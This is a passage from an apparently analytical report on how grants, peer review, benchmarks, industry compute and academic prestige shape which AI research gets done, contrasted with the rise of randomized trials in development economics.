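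Harms such as fraud, lost wages and accidents also enter Acemoglu's formula, through τ, and they reduce the amount of general research a planner would want, even when the spillovers to other research are large. A funder who leaves out either the benefits or the harms of general AI will get that amount wrong.

The most direct evidence would be a comparison of what the next $10 million would achieve if spent on general models or on social problems. Investors in a large company can roughly estimate the return on models from revenue. For social problems, the evidence has to come from trials and from whether tools that passed them then got the funding to spread. If tools with good results regularly go unfunded, work on measurable social problems needs more money, even if general models do too.

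## How public grants decide which research gets done

A government agency doesn't have to earn its money back, so it can pay for research that investors avoid, such as a five-year trial of an algebra tutor in poor school districts. But it rarely picks the project itself. The agency publishes a call for proposals, a panel of researchers scores the ones submitted, and the agency funds those with the best scores. The winners report their results and apply for more funding. Most of these steps favor projects that resemble the applicant's earlier work and will yield papers within three or four years.

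Economists have closely studied how public grants shape research, but mostly in biomedicine, especially at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They usually judge a grant by its papers, citations and patents, which databases already record, and seldom measure its effects on patients. Their findings are therefore better evidence of how scientists behave than of how research affects other people.

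### What agencies ask for

American agencies announce most competitive grants in a "notice of funding opportunity", which sets out the programme's purpose, who may apply, how reviewers will judge applications, and what the money can't be spent on. For *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) collected 40,514 of these notices from 2009 to 2024, leaving out defence and intelligence agencies. They searched for terms such as "machine learning" and read the matches. AI had a substantive role in 407 notices, or about 1%.

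| What the agency wanted | Notices |
|---|---|
| An AI tool as a main result | 60 |
| Research on AI or its uses | 124 |
| Teaching and careers in AI | 108 |
| Partnerships with AI businesses | 6 |
| Some other goal, with AI suggested as a method | 109 |

Applied AI whose impact is measured could come out of the 60 notices for tools, which ranged from software that finds faults in home heaters to algorithms that locate protected species in the Gulf of Mexico. It could also come out of the 109 notices that suggested AI as a method. In one of those, the housing department proposed using machine learning to identify tenants at risk of eviction. The impact of such a project is measured only if someone checks whether fewer tenants lose their homes.

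Agencies seldom ask for an evaluation in connection with AI. Only nine notices contained any review criteria or restrictions specific to AI, and all nine either required applicants to disclose something or discouraged or banned certain uses. The Library of Congress, for example, barred grantees from making teaching materials with generative AI. Bateyko and Levy recorded general conditions only when the agency tied them to AI, so some of the other notices may have required an evaluation of the whole project. One State Department office refused AI projects partly because it had no expert who could assess them.

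Agencies need to settle such requirements early, because they can rarely add rules once the money has gone out. In 2023 the housing department paid for security cameras to reduce crime in public housing, and some housing officials used them with facial recognition to track tenants. Members of Congress demanded action, but the officials hadn't broken any of the grant's rules, so the department could only ban automated surveillance in future grants. White House guidance requires agencies to test high-impact AI that they buy, but under both Biden and Trump it has exempted AI that they fund through grants.

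NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which gave most federal AI grant money in 2024, are missing from the data, probably because they host their own notices. The count therefore understates basic research. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019), which NSF supported, gives a better view of what computer scientists wanted from the agency. It opens with health, lifelong education and social opportunity as reasons to fund AI, but its research priorities are general abilities, such as combining separate AI skills into one system, working with people, and learning from small amounts of data.

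That step from social goals to general research could be reasonable. If general advances feed every application, as they might under Liu and Ma's model of research networks, a planner could take the same step. The roadmap also proposed "mission-driven" laboratories in hospitals, homes and schools, which would have been good places to run trials. Each would have had ten years of funding and about 100 subject experts and staff.

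Evidence from defence suggests that an agency that cares about one social problem shouldn't specify the tool it wants in detail. Acemoglu cites a finding by Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and Wong that the Defense Department's traditional research contracts had become less effective over time, while its more open-ended support for new areas produced more successful innovations. He also cites evidence that top-down incentives for Chinese academics badly distorted the direction of their research.

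A sensible compromise would be for funders to specify the outcome, such as higher algebra scores, and leave the method open. The defence result may not fully apply to education, because the Defense Department can buy what its inventors make, while the inventor of a good algebra tutor still has to find schools with the money to buy it.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Scientists seeking NIH grants can propose almost anything through an open channel or answer a "request for applications" on a topic the agency has chosen. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction. Myers scored how similar the words in each scientist's earlier abstracts were to the words in each request, then looked at who applied. A scientist who answers an unfamiliar request has judged the larger award and better odds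 to be worth the trouble. Myers also had to account for competition, because more money attracts more applicants, which makes scientists look less interested in money than they are.

Familiarity affected scientists' decisions to apply for grants far more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a request had roughly 100 times the effect on a scientist's decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), put the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10% more expected funding changes similarity by about 1%.

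Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reprints the abstract of an earlier draft, in which Myers estimates that moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation takes four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. As an example of this small shift, the American Council on Science and Health describes a researcher who develops a vaccine for one virus in a particular laboratory animal and switches to a different virus in the same animal.

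Suppose a government wants 500 researchers to make a move of that size towards children's reading difficulties, on four-year grants:

500 researchers × $1 million a year × 4 years = $2 billion

The $2 billion premium comes on top of the researchers' usual grants. If an extra $1 million a year gives a researcher four times the usual funds, the usual grant is about $333,000 a year, which adds another $667 million. For the full $2.67 billion, the government could instead give ordinary grants to 2,000 researchers who already work on reading. It should fund those people first, if they exist and have good proposals.

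The $500 million annual premium equals about a tenth of all federal AI grant money in 2024. It could easily be higher, since the distance from training language models to running trials in schools is surely more than one standard deviation. In the simplest version of Myers's model, the price rises in proportion to the distance, so a move of two standard deviations would cost $4 billion.

There are also reasons to think $2 billion is too high. ACSH reports that scientists wanted an award about 65% larger than they could have got by staying in their field, which is hard to reconcile with a fourfold increase. On a typical targeted grant of $2–3 million over four years, a 65% premium is $1.3–1.95 million, or $650–975 million for all 500 researchers. The annual cost also depends on how long they stay in the new field. ACSH says many return to their old interests when the award ends, while Myers's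 slides say the redirection persists. If all 500 stayed for twenty years, the $4 million premium for each would be $200,000 a year.

The premium isn't wasted either, because scientists spend it on research. In the draft, Myers found that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about the same. The published version is more favourable, and suggests that more productive scientists, again measured by publications, pursue the targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost.

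Nobody seems to have made the same estimate for AI researchers. They might cost less to redirect than biologists, since they can often switch datasets without new equipment or animals. But they also have better outside offers. In 2019, Gil and Selman warned that many AI faculty had left for industry, attracted by its data and computing resources.

### How reviewers choose

NIH sends each application to one of its "study sections", panels of scientists who work in the area. These panels have a reputation for caution, and often want a good deal of preliminary evidence before they support a project. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tell the story of Mario Capecchi, who applied to NIH in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on earlier work and advised Capecchi to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells.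 Capecchi put nearly all the money into that one and shared a Nobel prize for it in 2007. (A story like this proves little, of course, since the scientists who ignored their reviewers and failed don't get to tell it.)

When public funders ask for preliminary evidence, this favours general models, which laboratories can test quickly, over AI tools that need a field trial. To get early results for a school tool, researchers have to run a term-long pilot with teachers and pupils, and that pilot needs a grant too.

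In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned proposals to evaluators, creating 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field.

Those two results have mixed implications for measured AI projects. A panel of computer scientists who know little about schools might score an education trial leniently. A randomized evaluation also isn't usually novel in the sense that worried these evaluators, since the method is decades old. A bias against novelty could hurt a proposal for an unusual AI model just as much. The experiment gives good reason to expect panels to favour familiar science, but it doesn't show that they prefer general capabilities to social problems.

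*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reviews an analysis of more than 130,000 NIH grants, in which a peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer later patents. The economists compared grants from the same panel and year and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution, so reviewers seem to see something in a proposal that isn't on the applicant's CV.

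But that analysis covered grants across a wide range of scores, and the hard decisions fall in a narrow one. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the 102,740 grants that scored in the best 20%. Within that group, scores barely distinguished productive grants from unproductive ones. Given one more productive grant and one less productive grant, the more productive one would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Reviewers could pick out the top 2%, but scores between 2% and 20% had almost no relationship to productivity.

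Most funders accept between 10% and 20% of applications. The Statecraft interview *What's wrong with NIH grants* puts NIH's success rate at 60% in the 1950s and 10% in 2025, so the cutoff now falls in the range where review scores predict least.

Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, think neither result is a fair test. They worked at the NIH centre that runs peer review, so they had a stake in the answer, but their objection is a good one. NIH funds few applications with weaker scores and chooses those deliberately, so they are not typical of applications with similar scores. Its institutes also negotiate with applicants to fix problems that reviewers raised, and a fixed project may do better than its score would suggest. Either practice would make reviewers seem worse at judging applications than they are.

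### Lotteries

If panels can't rank the good proposals, a funder could let them remove the bad ones and draw lots among the rest. *Research Funding*, a 2016 article, argues for this "modified lottery" based on the same 20% result. Several funders have tried versions of it, including New Zealand's Health Research Council, which has used a lottery for some grants since 2013, and the British Academy, which began a trial with its small grants in 2022. These schemes show that a lottery is workable, but there is little evidence so far on whether it leads to better research.

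Awarding grants by lottery would only partly change the direction of research. Suppose a panel judges 1,000 applications good enough to fund, 50 of them are trials of AI tools for social problems, and the agency can afford 100 grants. A draw would pick about five of the trials. That helps if the panel would have picked only two by ranking, but the number of trials funded still depends on how many researchers propose them.

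The larger benefit of a grant lottery may be that the funder can follow both winners and losers for ten years and measure what its grants achieve. It could also randomize the type of grant, giving some winners long grants and others short ones.

UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, set up a Metascience Unit in 2024 to run experiments on its own funding and pay for outside studies. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants American agencies to have similar units with the power to order trials across programmes, not just advise. Large public programmes may be the slowest to adopt the idea. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), a practitioner's critique, argues that foundations and investors can change how they allocate money more easily than strategic public programmes like Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research fund.

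### The terms of the award

An NIH grant pays for a particular project, and the applicant must plan its experiments years ahead. The Good Science Project, a newsletter on science policy, quotes the rule that a grantee needs NIH's approval before changing the specific aims of the award. That rule is partly helpful for trials, because researchers who choose their main outcome in advance can't switch to a more flattering one afterwards. But an AI tool may go through several versions during a five-year grant, and a team that must ask permission for each change of plan might well end up testing a product that no school would still choose.

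The federal government has changed other grant terms since 2025. In August 2025, President Trump ordered agencies, including NIH and NSF, to have senior appointees review new funding notices and awards without routinely deferring to peer reviewers. An appointee could use this power to give trials priority or to cancel them midway. NIH also tried to impose a 15% cap on what it pays universities for indirect costs, such as utilities, laboratories and administrative staff. IFP estimated that the cap would cost biomedical research $4 billion a year if it survived in court. A federal judge blocked it in 2025.

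NIH has usually paid for a five-year grant one year at a time. The Nation (2026) reports that the White House wants NIH to put the whole cost of a grant into its 2026 budget, which would leave less money for new grants.

When an agency switches from paying for grants annually to paying for them upfront, it can temporarily start fewer new ones. An imaginary agency with $100 million a year, whose grants each cost $500,000 a year for five years, can support 200 grants at a time and start 40 new ones each year if it pays annually. In the year it switches, it still owes $80 million on 160 older grants, which leaves $20 million, enough for eight new grants at $2.5 million each. The number of new grants rises to 16 the next year, then 24, 32 and finally back to 40, by which time the agency has started 80 fewer grants than it would have under annual payment.

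The new system has one advantage for slow work, since a team that already has five years of money needn't worry about next year's budget. But it hurts researchers who apply during the four lean years, when panels have to be much choosier. Someone proposing an unfamiliar kind of project probably fares worse in those years than an established laboratory.

### Reports and renewals

Towards the end of a grant, a scientist needs results to show for it. In the best-known study of this pressure, Azoulay and colleagues compared NIH's standard grants with the investigator programme of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity. The NIH grants typically lasted three to five years, and the agency was unforgiving at renewal. HHMI chooses people rather than projects, appoints most of them for five years, and usually renews them at least once. At review it asks for a scientist's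 five best papers and a short plan, and it gives anyone it drops two more years of funding. HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second. Recent achievements clearly affected the decision only at the second review.

The economists compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who worked in the same fields and depended largely on NIH. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI's choices at the start, and dropped 49 people who had no reasonable match. They estimate that HHMI appointment led to 39% more papers overall and 97% more papers in the most-cited 1%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more "flops", papers that did worse than anything they had written before. Their topics changed more too, with about 10% less overlap between the keywords of their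 earlier and later papers.

The failures are the most persuasive evidence that HHMI's funding approach affected its scientists' work. If HHMI had only picked brilliant people, one would expect more hits but not more failures. Azoulay and colleagues still can't rule out that the judges chose scientists who were about to branch out anyway. HHMI's budgets were also generous, and its scientists published no more per dollar than NIH's. It is unclear whether the approach would work for ordinary scientists, since HHMI takes only exceptional ones.

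The two groups performed about the same for the first three years after appointment, and HHMI's scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder that judged them after three years would have seen no benefit. A school trial has a similar timetable, with a year to recruit schools, a year or two of teaching, and then exam results to collect and analyse.

But HHMI gives its scientists freedom as well as time, so its grants don't direct them towards any particular social problem. An AI researcher with five unconditional years might well spend them on a better general model. Long grants give researchers time for slow work, but the funder still has to pay something like Myers's premium to change the topic. A long grant tied to one measured outcome would provide both time and direction, though none of these studies tested such a grant.

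Funders may change what researchers propose more than what they go on to study. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares project descriptions in European Union and NIH programmes with the resulting papers. The funders' strategies clearly reshaped the projects but affected the papers more moderately. The study attributes the difference to constraints on how health knowledge is produced. Applicants may also find it easier to rewrite a proposal than to change what their laboratory can do.

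Grants also have effects that no grantee reports. Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat measured some of these for NIH, in a study that Myers summarizes. NIH gives each application a raw score but funds by rank, so some applications win only because their competitors happened to be weak. As a result, some research areas get more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise, and the economists could compare the patents that followed.

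An additional $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.3 more patents by private companies. About 30% of grants produced research that a company's patent later cited. Half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one NIH had meant to fund, which benefits medicine as a whole but makes it harder to use NIH funding to target one disease.

The economists also estimated that each dollar of NIH funding led to between $0.40 and $1.70 of drug revenue, in present value. Revenue depends on what patients can pay, and patent counts miss anything that nobody patents. A grant that paid for a free reading program and a trial showing that it worked would score zero on both measures.

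## What AI researchers are rewarded for

Investors and grant panels decide which projects get money, but AI researchers also want the approval of their peers, who decide what gets published and influence who gets hired. Acemoglu counts this kind of prestige among the reasons research can go in the wrong direction. In much of AI, the quickest way to earn prestige is to get a high score on a test the field already uses.

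### How a benchmark rewards researchers

A benchmark is a public set of tasks with agreed answers and a rule for scoring. ImageNet, for example, is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a program's score is the share it labels correctly. A researcher downloads the test, changes part of a program, runs it and compares the score with everyone else's, often on a public ranking called a leaderboard. A researcher with the highest score so far, called "state of the art", has a clear claim to put in a paper, and reviewers who know the benchmark can judge that claim quickly. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) describes acceptance at the leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, as valuable to researchers because the field uses it to judge them.

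*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) calls state-of-the-art performance a key factor in peer review, but its importance varies across computer science. In the interviews for *The Trust Paradox* (2026), all three researchers who work on language said reviewers expect comparisons with the best current models. Human-computer interaction researchers could publish with older models, and privacy researchers had to supply proofs instead of scores. Three people is a tiny sample, but language is the area closest to today's general models.

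Companies also gain from high benchmark scores. Thais (2024) writes in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet to get better scores for its marketing.

A field trial of an algebra tutor offers few of these rewards because it is slow and uses a familiar method. The researcher has to persuade schools and teachers to take part, and the tutor may run on a language model that somebody else built. The researcher gets one paper at the end, and may have to report that the tutor made no difference.

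A doctoral student with five years can complete ten six-month benchmark projects. If one project in three leads to a paper, the student will publish 3.3 papers on average, with less than a 2% chance of publishing none. A student who instead spends four years running a trial of an AI tutor will publish at most one paper. A hiring committee that counts papers will prefer the first student, even though a school deciding whether to buy the tutor would learn more from the trial.

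### What the leading papers value

AI researchers have long complained about this. *Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012) surveyed 152 papers from the 2011 ICML conference. Of the 148 that included experiments, 34 used only synthetic data or standard datasets from an archive at the University of California, Irvine. Only one interpreted its results in the context of the field the data came from.

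The archive includes a dataset for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Wagstaff points out that 80% accuracy might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, while someone about to eat a mushroom needs 99% or better. An average score across the iris and mushroom datasets hides that difference. Wagstaff also saw no sign that the work on these datasets had affected botany or the study of fungi.

Wagstaff divides a research programme into three stages. Researchers first find a problem and collect the data, then build and test a method, and finally interpret the results and persuade people to use them. Mainstream machine learning venues generally published work from only the middle stage. As an example of the whole process, Wagstaff cites a system for detecting oxygen deprivation in babies during labour. It could have caught half the cases early enough for doctors to intervene, with a false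 alarm rate of 7.5%, and its developers went on to clinical trials.

Birhane and colleagues studied what researchers present as good about their own work. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences by hand from 100 of the most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Performance appeared as a value in 96% of the papers, and generalization, meaning that a method also works on new data or tasks, in 89%. 68% mentioned no need in society, and only 4% made a rigorous attempt to connect the research to one. Two papers mentioned possible harms.

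A paper can be useful without saying so, through the spillovers of general research. The selection also leaves out most of the field, since it deliberately covers highly cited conference papers. Conference papers made up only 24% of AI publications in 2024, against 63% for journal articles, according to Stanford HAI. The evidence from Wagstaff and from Birhane and colleagues therefore covers the most prestigious work, and there may be a good deal of applied AI research elsewhere.

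It also doesn't show that money shaped these values. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends the approach to other parts of computer science, but leaves for later work whether the values correlate with citations or funding sources.

### Have the topics narrowed?

For *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) downloaded 1.84 million papers from arXiv, a site where scientists post research before peer review, and picked out those about AI. They used software to sort the words in the abstracts into several hundred topics. They treated AI research as diverse when papers were spread evenly over many unlike topics, and measured this in several ways.

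By most of these measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012, as researchers took up deep learning (neural networks with many layers), and stopped rising in 2017. "Narrowing" is a strong word for this, because the number of papers was growing quickly, so work on almost every topic could have grown while diversity stayed flat.

Papers with a company author concentrated on subjects such as online advertising, recommendation systems and making graphics chips run faster, while papers without one were more likely to cover medical scans, health care, epidemics, and law and ethics. In samples of equal size, company research was less diverse on every measure. The difference is weaker when Klinger and colleagues compare individual organizations and adjust for how much each one published. Company research is still less diverse in most of the 18 versions of that calculation, but the difference is statistically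 clear in only five.

Company papers were also cited more, averaging 26 citations against 14 for the rest. They still received about twice as many after adjustments for year, topic and number of institutions. Some of the most prestigious American universities, including MIT and Stanford, had narrow research profiles too, and they work closely with companies. But Klinger and colleagues say their study is descriptive, so companies may have pulled academics towards deep learning, or both may have moved there because it worked.

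Their data end in 2020, and later studies find further concentration on language models. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) covers more than 100,000 papers from over 20 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and reports exponential growth in topics related to language models. Reasoning, long texts and training models on human preferences each passed 200 papers a year. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) tracks 150 topics and suggests that deep learning has overshadowed some of the others. Neither result shows that work on health or schools has shrunk, because a paper on language models can also be about health or schools.

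### Industry's share

The best-known figures come from a 2023 *Science* paper by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* summarizes them.

| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs hired | 21% (2004) | about 70% (2020) |
| Papers at ten leading conferences, including joint papers | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
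| Best results on 20 benchmarks, including joint work | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |
| Largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |

Stanford HAI counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Industry made 87 of them (91.6%), universities made one, universities and companies together made five, and other organizations made two. Industry's share is a good measure of who builds general capabilities but a poor measure of who does AI research, because Epoch AI compiles the list by hand, using criteria such as state-of-the-art results, historical significance and citations. A modest reading program with excellent trial results would probably never appear on it.

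Universities still produce most AI publications, with 68% in 2024 compared with industry's 11.5%. Industry produced 19 of the 100 most cited papers in 2022 and six in 2024. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that company-affiliated papers at five AI conferences have become less common since peaking in 2018–2021.

This more likely reflects companies publishing less of what they know than academics regaining control of the agenda. Academics can't cite or build on undisclosed methods. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 came out without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as the size of their largest models.

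Academic and industry researchers write far fewer arXiv papers together than they would if authors teamed up at random, according to *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026). But *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that joint papers have become more common at leading conferences since 2017 or 2018. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) finds that industry-funded papers are cited more but are more insular in what they cite.

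### Why control of computing power matters

A research group needs thousands of specialized chips to train a leading language model. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics chips at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. The plan for America's National AI Research Resource had a budget of $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year, roughly a twentieth of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2025. Researchers at the top tier of American research universities used about three quarters of the time on national computing resources between 2014 and 2023.

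A group that can't train a large model has to study one that a company has released. If the company allows access only over the internet, researchers can send the model questions and analyse the answers, but they can't look inside it or retrain it without part of its data to see which texts it learned fractions from. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report from a National Science Foundation workshop, notes that this limits the kinds of research academics can do. Many instead adapt smaller models that they can download and run themselves. In either case, companies' decisions about what to build and release largely determine what other researchers can study.

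Companies even control much of the access meant for academics. *After the Award* (2026) identified ten programmes, all with public terms, that give academic or nonprofit researchers access to frontier models or computing power for AI. The models' developers run six of them, and only one belongs to a public agency.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) finds that papers using more computing power get more citations, but finds no strong link between computing power and whether the researchers work in universities or industry. The second finding seems to contradict the survey, but a study of published papers misses the academics who gave up for lack of chips, so it can't settle how many there are. Reviewers asked one researcher in *The Trust Paradox* why a study hadn't used larger models, which an academic budget couldn't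 cover.

A shortage of chips matters less than it seems for research that measures progress on social problems. A trial of an algebra tutor can use a company's model over the internet, and most of the money is spent in schools. An academic with four chips might do better to run trials, where the big laboratories have less of an advantage. The main obstacle is that trials earn little credit in computer science.

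### The case for benchmarks

A public test lets an unknown researcher show that a method works without a famous supervisor or a friendly reviewer. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won the ImageNet competition with a neural network they had trained on two graphics chips, and much of the field changed direction as a result. In a more recent example, Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Its makers achieved this largely by choosing and cleaning the training data carefully, and few people would have believed them without shared tests.

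This argument is weaker than it was in 2012, since industry now holds nearly all the top scores. Leaderboards also have problems. One review of a popular search benchmark found no statistically significant difference among the top three models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that on Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, companies that kept their models private tended to score higher. Scores also seemed to rise with the number of models a company released and the number of votes those models received. *Position* (2026) argues that the field should reward ideas over small gains in score, but still calls benchmarks indispensable infrastructure.

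Researchers also have a good scientific reason to prefer general methods, which have often overtaken specialized ones. For decades many researchers wrote rules for each task by hand. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) says neural networks that learn from examples began to beat the alternatives soundly in 2012. It credits machines that were 10,000 times faster, and the extra training data they could handle, more than any new algorithm. A student who spent the 2010s building a specialized program to mark essays would probably have seen a general language model do it better a few years later.

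But many of the key ideas behind deep learning date from the 1950s to the 1980s, and they survived because some researchers kept working on them while other methods did better. General methods also do worse on some problems. *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues, 2024) notes that random forests, a simple older technique, do better than celebrated image models on many problems involving satellite images. Even a general model that did best on every benchmark would still need to be tested in a trial.

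### Where applied work can be published

Rolnick and colleagues distinguish "methods-driven" research, which aims to do well on standard benchmarks, from "application-driven" research, which starts from a practical problem and the people who have it. They report that reviewers at machine learning conferences often object to application-driven papers because the datasets are unfamiliar, the use is too narrow, the method is too simple, or the work only combines existing parts. Reviewers have dismissed whole fields, such as agriculture and health care, as niche.

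Hiring makes the problem worse. Application-driven researchers publish less because they often have to collect their own data and win partners' trust, and hiring committees often don't know how to judge them. Many senior people in the area took it up only after they had a job and a reputation. Rolnick and colleagues do this kind of work themselves and rely on their experience rather than a count of rejected papers, so it is hard to say how common the objections are.

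They also think application-driven research benefits the rest of the field. The Fourier Neural Operator, a method invented for equations of fluid flow, now helps to sharpen climate data and predict the properties of materials.

Conferences and journals have responded to some extent. NeurIPS has a track for datasets and benchmarks, and AAAI, another large AI conference, has one for social impact. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* has run a special issue on climate change. Wagstaff also mentions an older venue, the Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence conference, that publishes more than the middle stage of research. Rolnick and colleagues call the progress slow but meaningful, and hope that separate tracks will eventually become unnecessary.

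Making more room for applied papers doesn't necessarily lead researchers to measure outcomes more often. The NeurIPS track publishes new tests and tasks, so it rewards researchers for building more realistic benchmarks, not for measuring effects on patients or pupils. In their general advice to reviewers, Rolnick and colleagues don't require an effect on people. They ask for well-documented data, comparisons with both older methods and the latest ones, and some importance to machine learning itself. They say papers that apply existing techniques to a narrow problem mostly belong in the journals of the field concerned, such as *Nature Digital Medicine*. By that standard, a randomized trial of a tutor built on somebody else's language model isn't a machine learning paper.

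That boundary is defensible, since a conference on algorithms may not have reviewers who can check a trial. But some senior computer scientists want the field to care more about trials. Cuéllar and colleagues, who include Google's Jeff Dean, want randomized trials or similar studies before AI spreads in high-stakes areas such as medicine. They think the market can judge lower-risk tools, such as those for programmers.

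Computer science departments would also have to give credit for such trials. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that hiring committees ask for a reference from an expert outside computing, which would help a candidate whose best paper appeared in an education journal. Economics candidates with a good trial don't need special treatment.

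## How randomized evaluation won funding in development economics

Economists now reward young researchers for good trials, but this is fairly new. Economists had run few randomized trials when Michael Kremer finished his doctorate in the early 1990s, because trials were slow and expensive, according to Community Jameel's *How randomised trials and the town of Busia, Kenya changed economics*. In 2019 Kremer shared a Nobel Prize for running them in poor countries, and by then foundations, aid agencies and the World Bank were paying for trials. Researchers who want to test AI tools on social problems need a similar change, and their chances depend partly on whether the conditions that helped development economists also hold for AI.

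### From a Kenyan charity to the Nobel Prize

The Nobel committee's background paper, *Understanding Development and Poverty Alleviation* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2019), traces randomized evaluation to crop studies a century ago and to medicine after the Second World War. American researchers had also used it to test welfare reforms, usually as large packages that a public agency had already designed. Kremer instead broke the question of how to improve schooling into small pieces and tested them separately.

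Kremer's opportunity to run a randomized controlled trial (RCT) came through a friend, as Ogden (2020) recounts in *RCTs in Development Economics, Their Critics and Their Evolution*. Paul Lipeyah worked for ICS, a charity in Kenya, and had to pick seven primary schools to receive new textbooks. A charity that can afford only seven schools has to leave the others out anyway, so it loses little by choosing by lottery. Over the next few years, Kremer and various colleagues ran five trials in western Kenya.

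| What the schools received | Start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | 1996 | No gain in average scores, though the ablest pupils did better |
| Flip charts | 1997 | No effect on learning |
| Deworming pills | 1998 | Less absence, no gain in scores |
| Bonuses for teachers | 1998 | Higher scores only on the exams that determined the bonus |
| School meals | 2000 | Less absence, no gain in scores |

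Kremer told The New York Times that the textbook result was a total shock. The deworming trial had the most influence. It covered 75 schools and cut absence by more than 25%, according to the University of Chicago Magazine.

The disappointments shaped what economists tried next. In 2000 Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo of MIT started a trial in the Indian cities of Mumbai and Vadodara. In Vadodara, fewer than one in five third-grade pupils could correctly answer maths questions from the first-grade curriculum, so more third-grade textbooks were unlikely to help them. The economists tested separate lessons with a teaching assistant for struggling pupils, and two hours a week of maths games on a shared computer for fourth-graders. The trial involved more than 15,000 pupils over two years, and both remedies raised scores substantially.

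Trials like these need permanent staff to survey families and deal with schools. The economist Dean Karlan founded Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA) in 2002 to help researchers run them, and Banerjee, Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan founded J-PAL at MIT in 2003. MDWiki's *Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab* says the head of MIT's economics department approved J-PAL's first funding partly to persuade Duflo and colleagues not to leave. Mohammed Jameel, a Saudi businessman, endowed the lab in 2005.

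Larger institutions followed. The World Bank set up an impact evaluation unit in 2005, and the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie) opened in 2008 with support from the Gates and Hewlett foundations, among others. J-PAL's *By the Numbers* (2026) reports 103 evaluations in its network in 2003 and 2,566 in 2025. J-PAL has also trained more than 32,000 people to run them.

Randomized trials spread quickly in academic journals too. In 2000 the five leading economics journals published 21 articles on development, none of them a randomized trial. In 2015 they published 32, ten of them trials, according to Duflo's count in the World Bank's *Have RCTs taken over development economics?* Trials therefore account for almost all the growth.

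The American Economic Association opened a public registry in 2013, where researchers can record which outcomes they plan to measure before they have any results. Ogden cites a study of medical trials in which findings of "no effect" became much more common once researchers had to file such plans. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, reports just under 1,000 new entries in 2019 and about 1,650 in 2024 across this registry and a smaller one for development. Some of the rise may come from journals that now require registration.

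Some donors began to follow trial results. In the 2000s aid workers disagreed about whether charities should give mosquito nets away, since people might not value free ones. Pascaline Dupas, an economist who had helped start a charity that paid for nets, ran a trial that varied the price. GiveWell relied on that study when it directed $100 million to free nets. Ogden, who chairs GiveWell, says the argument over charging has largely disappeared.

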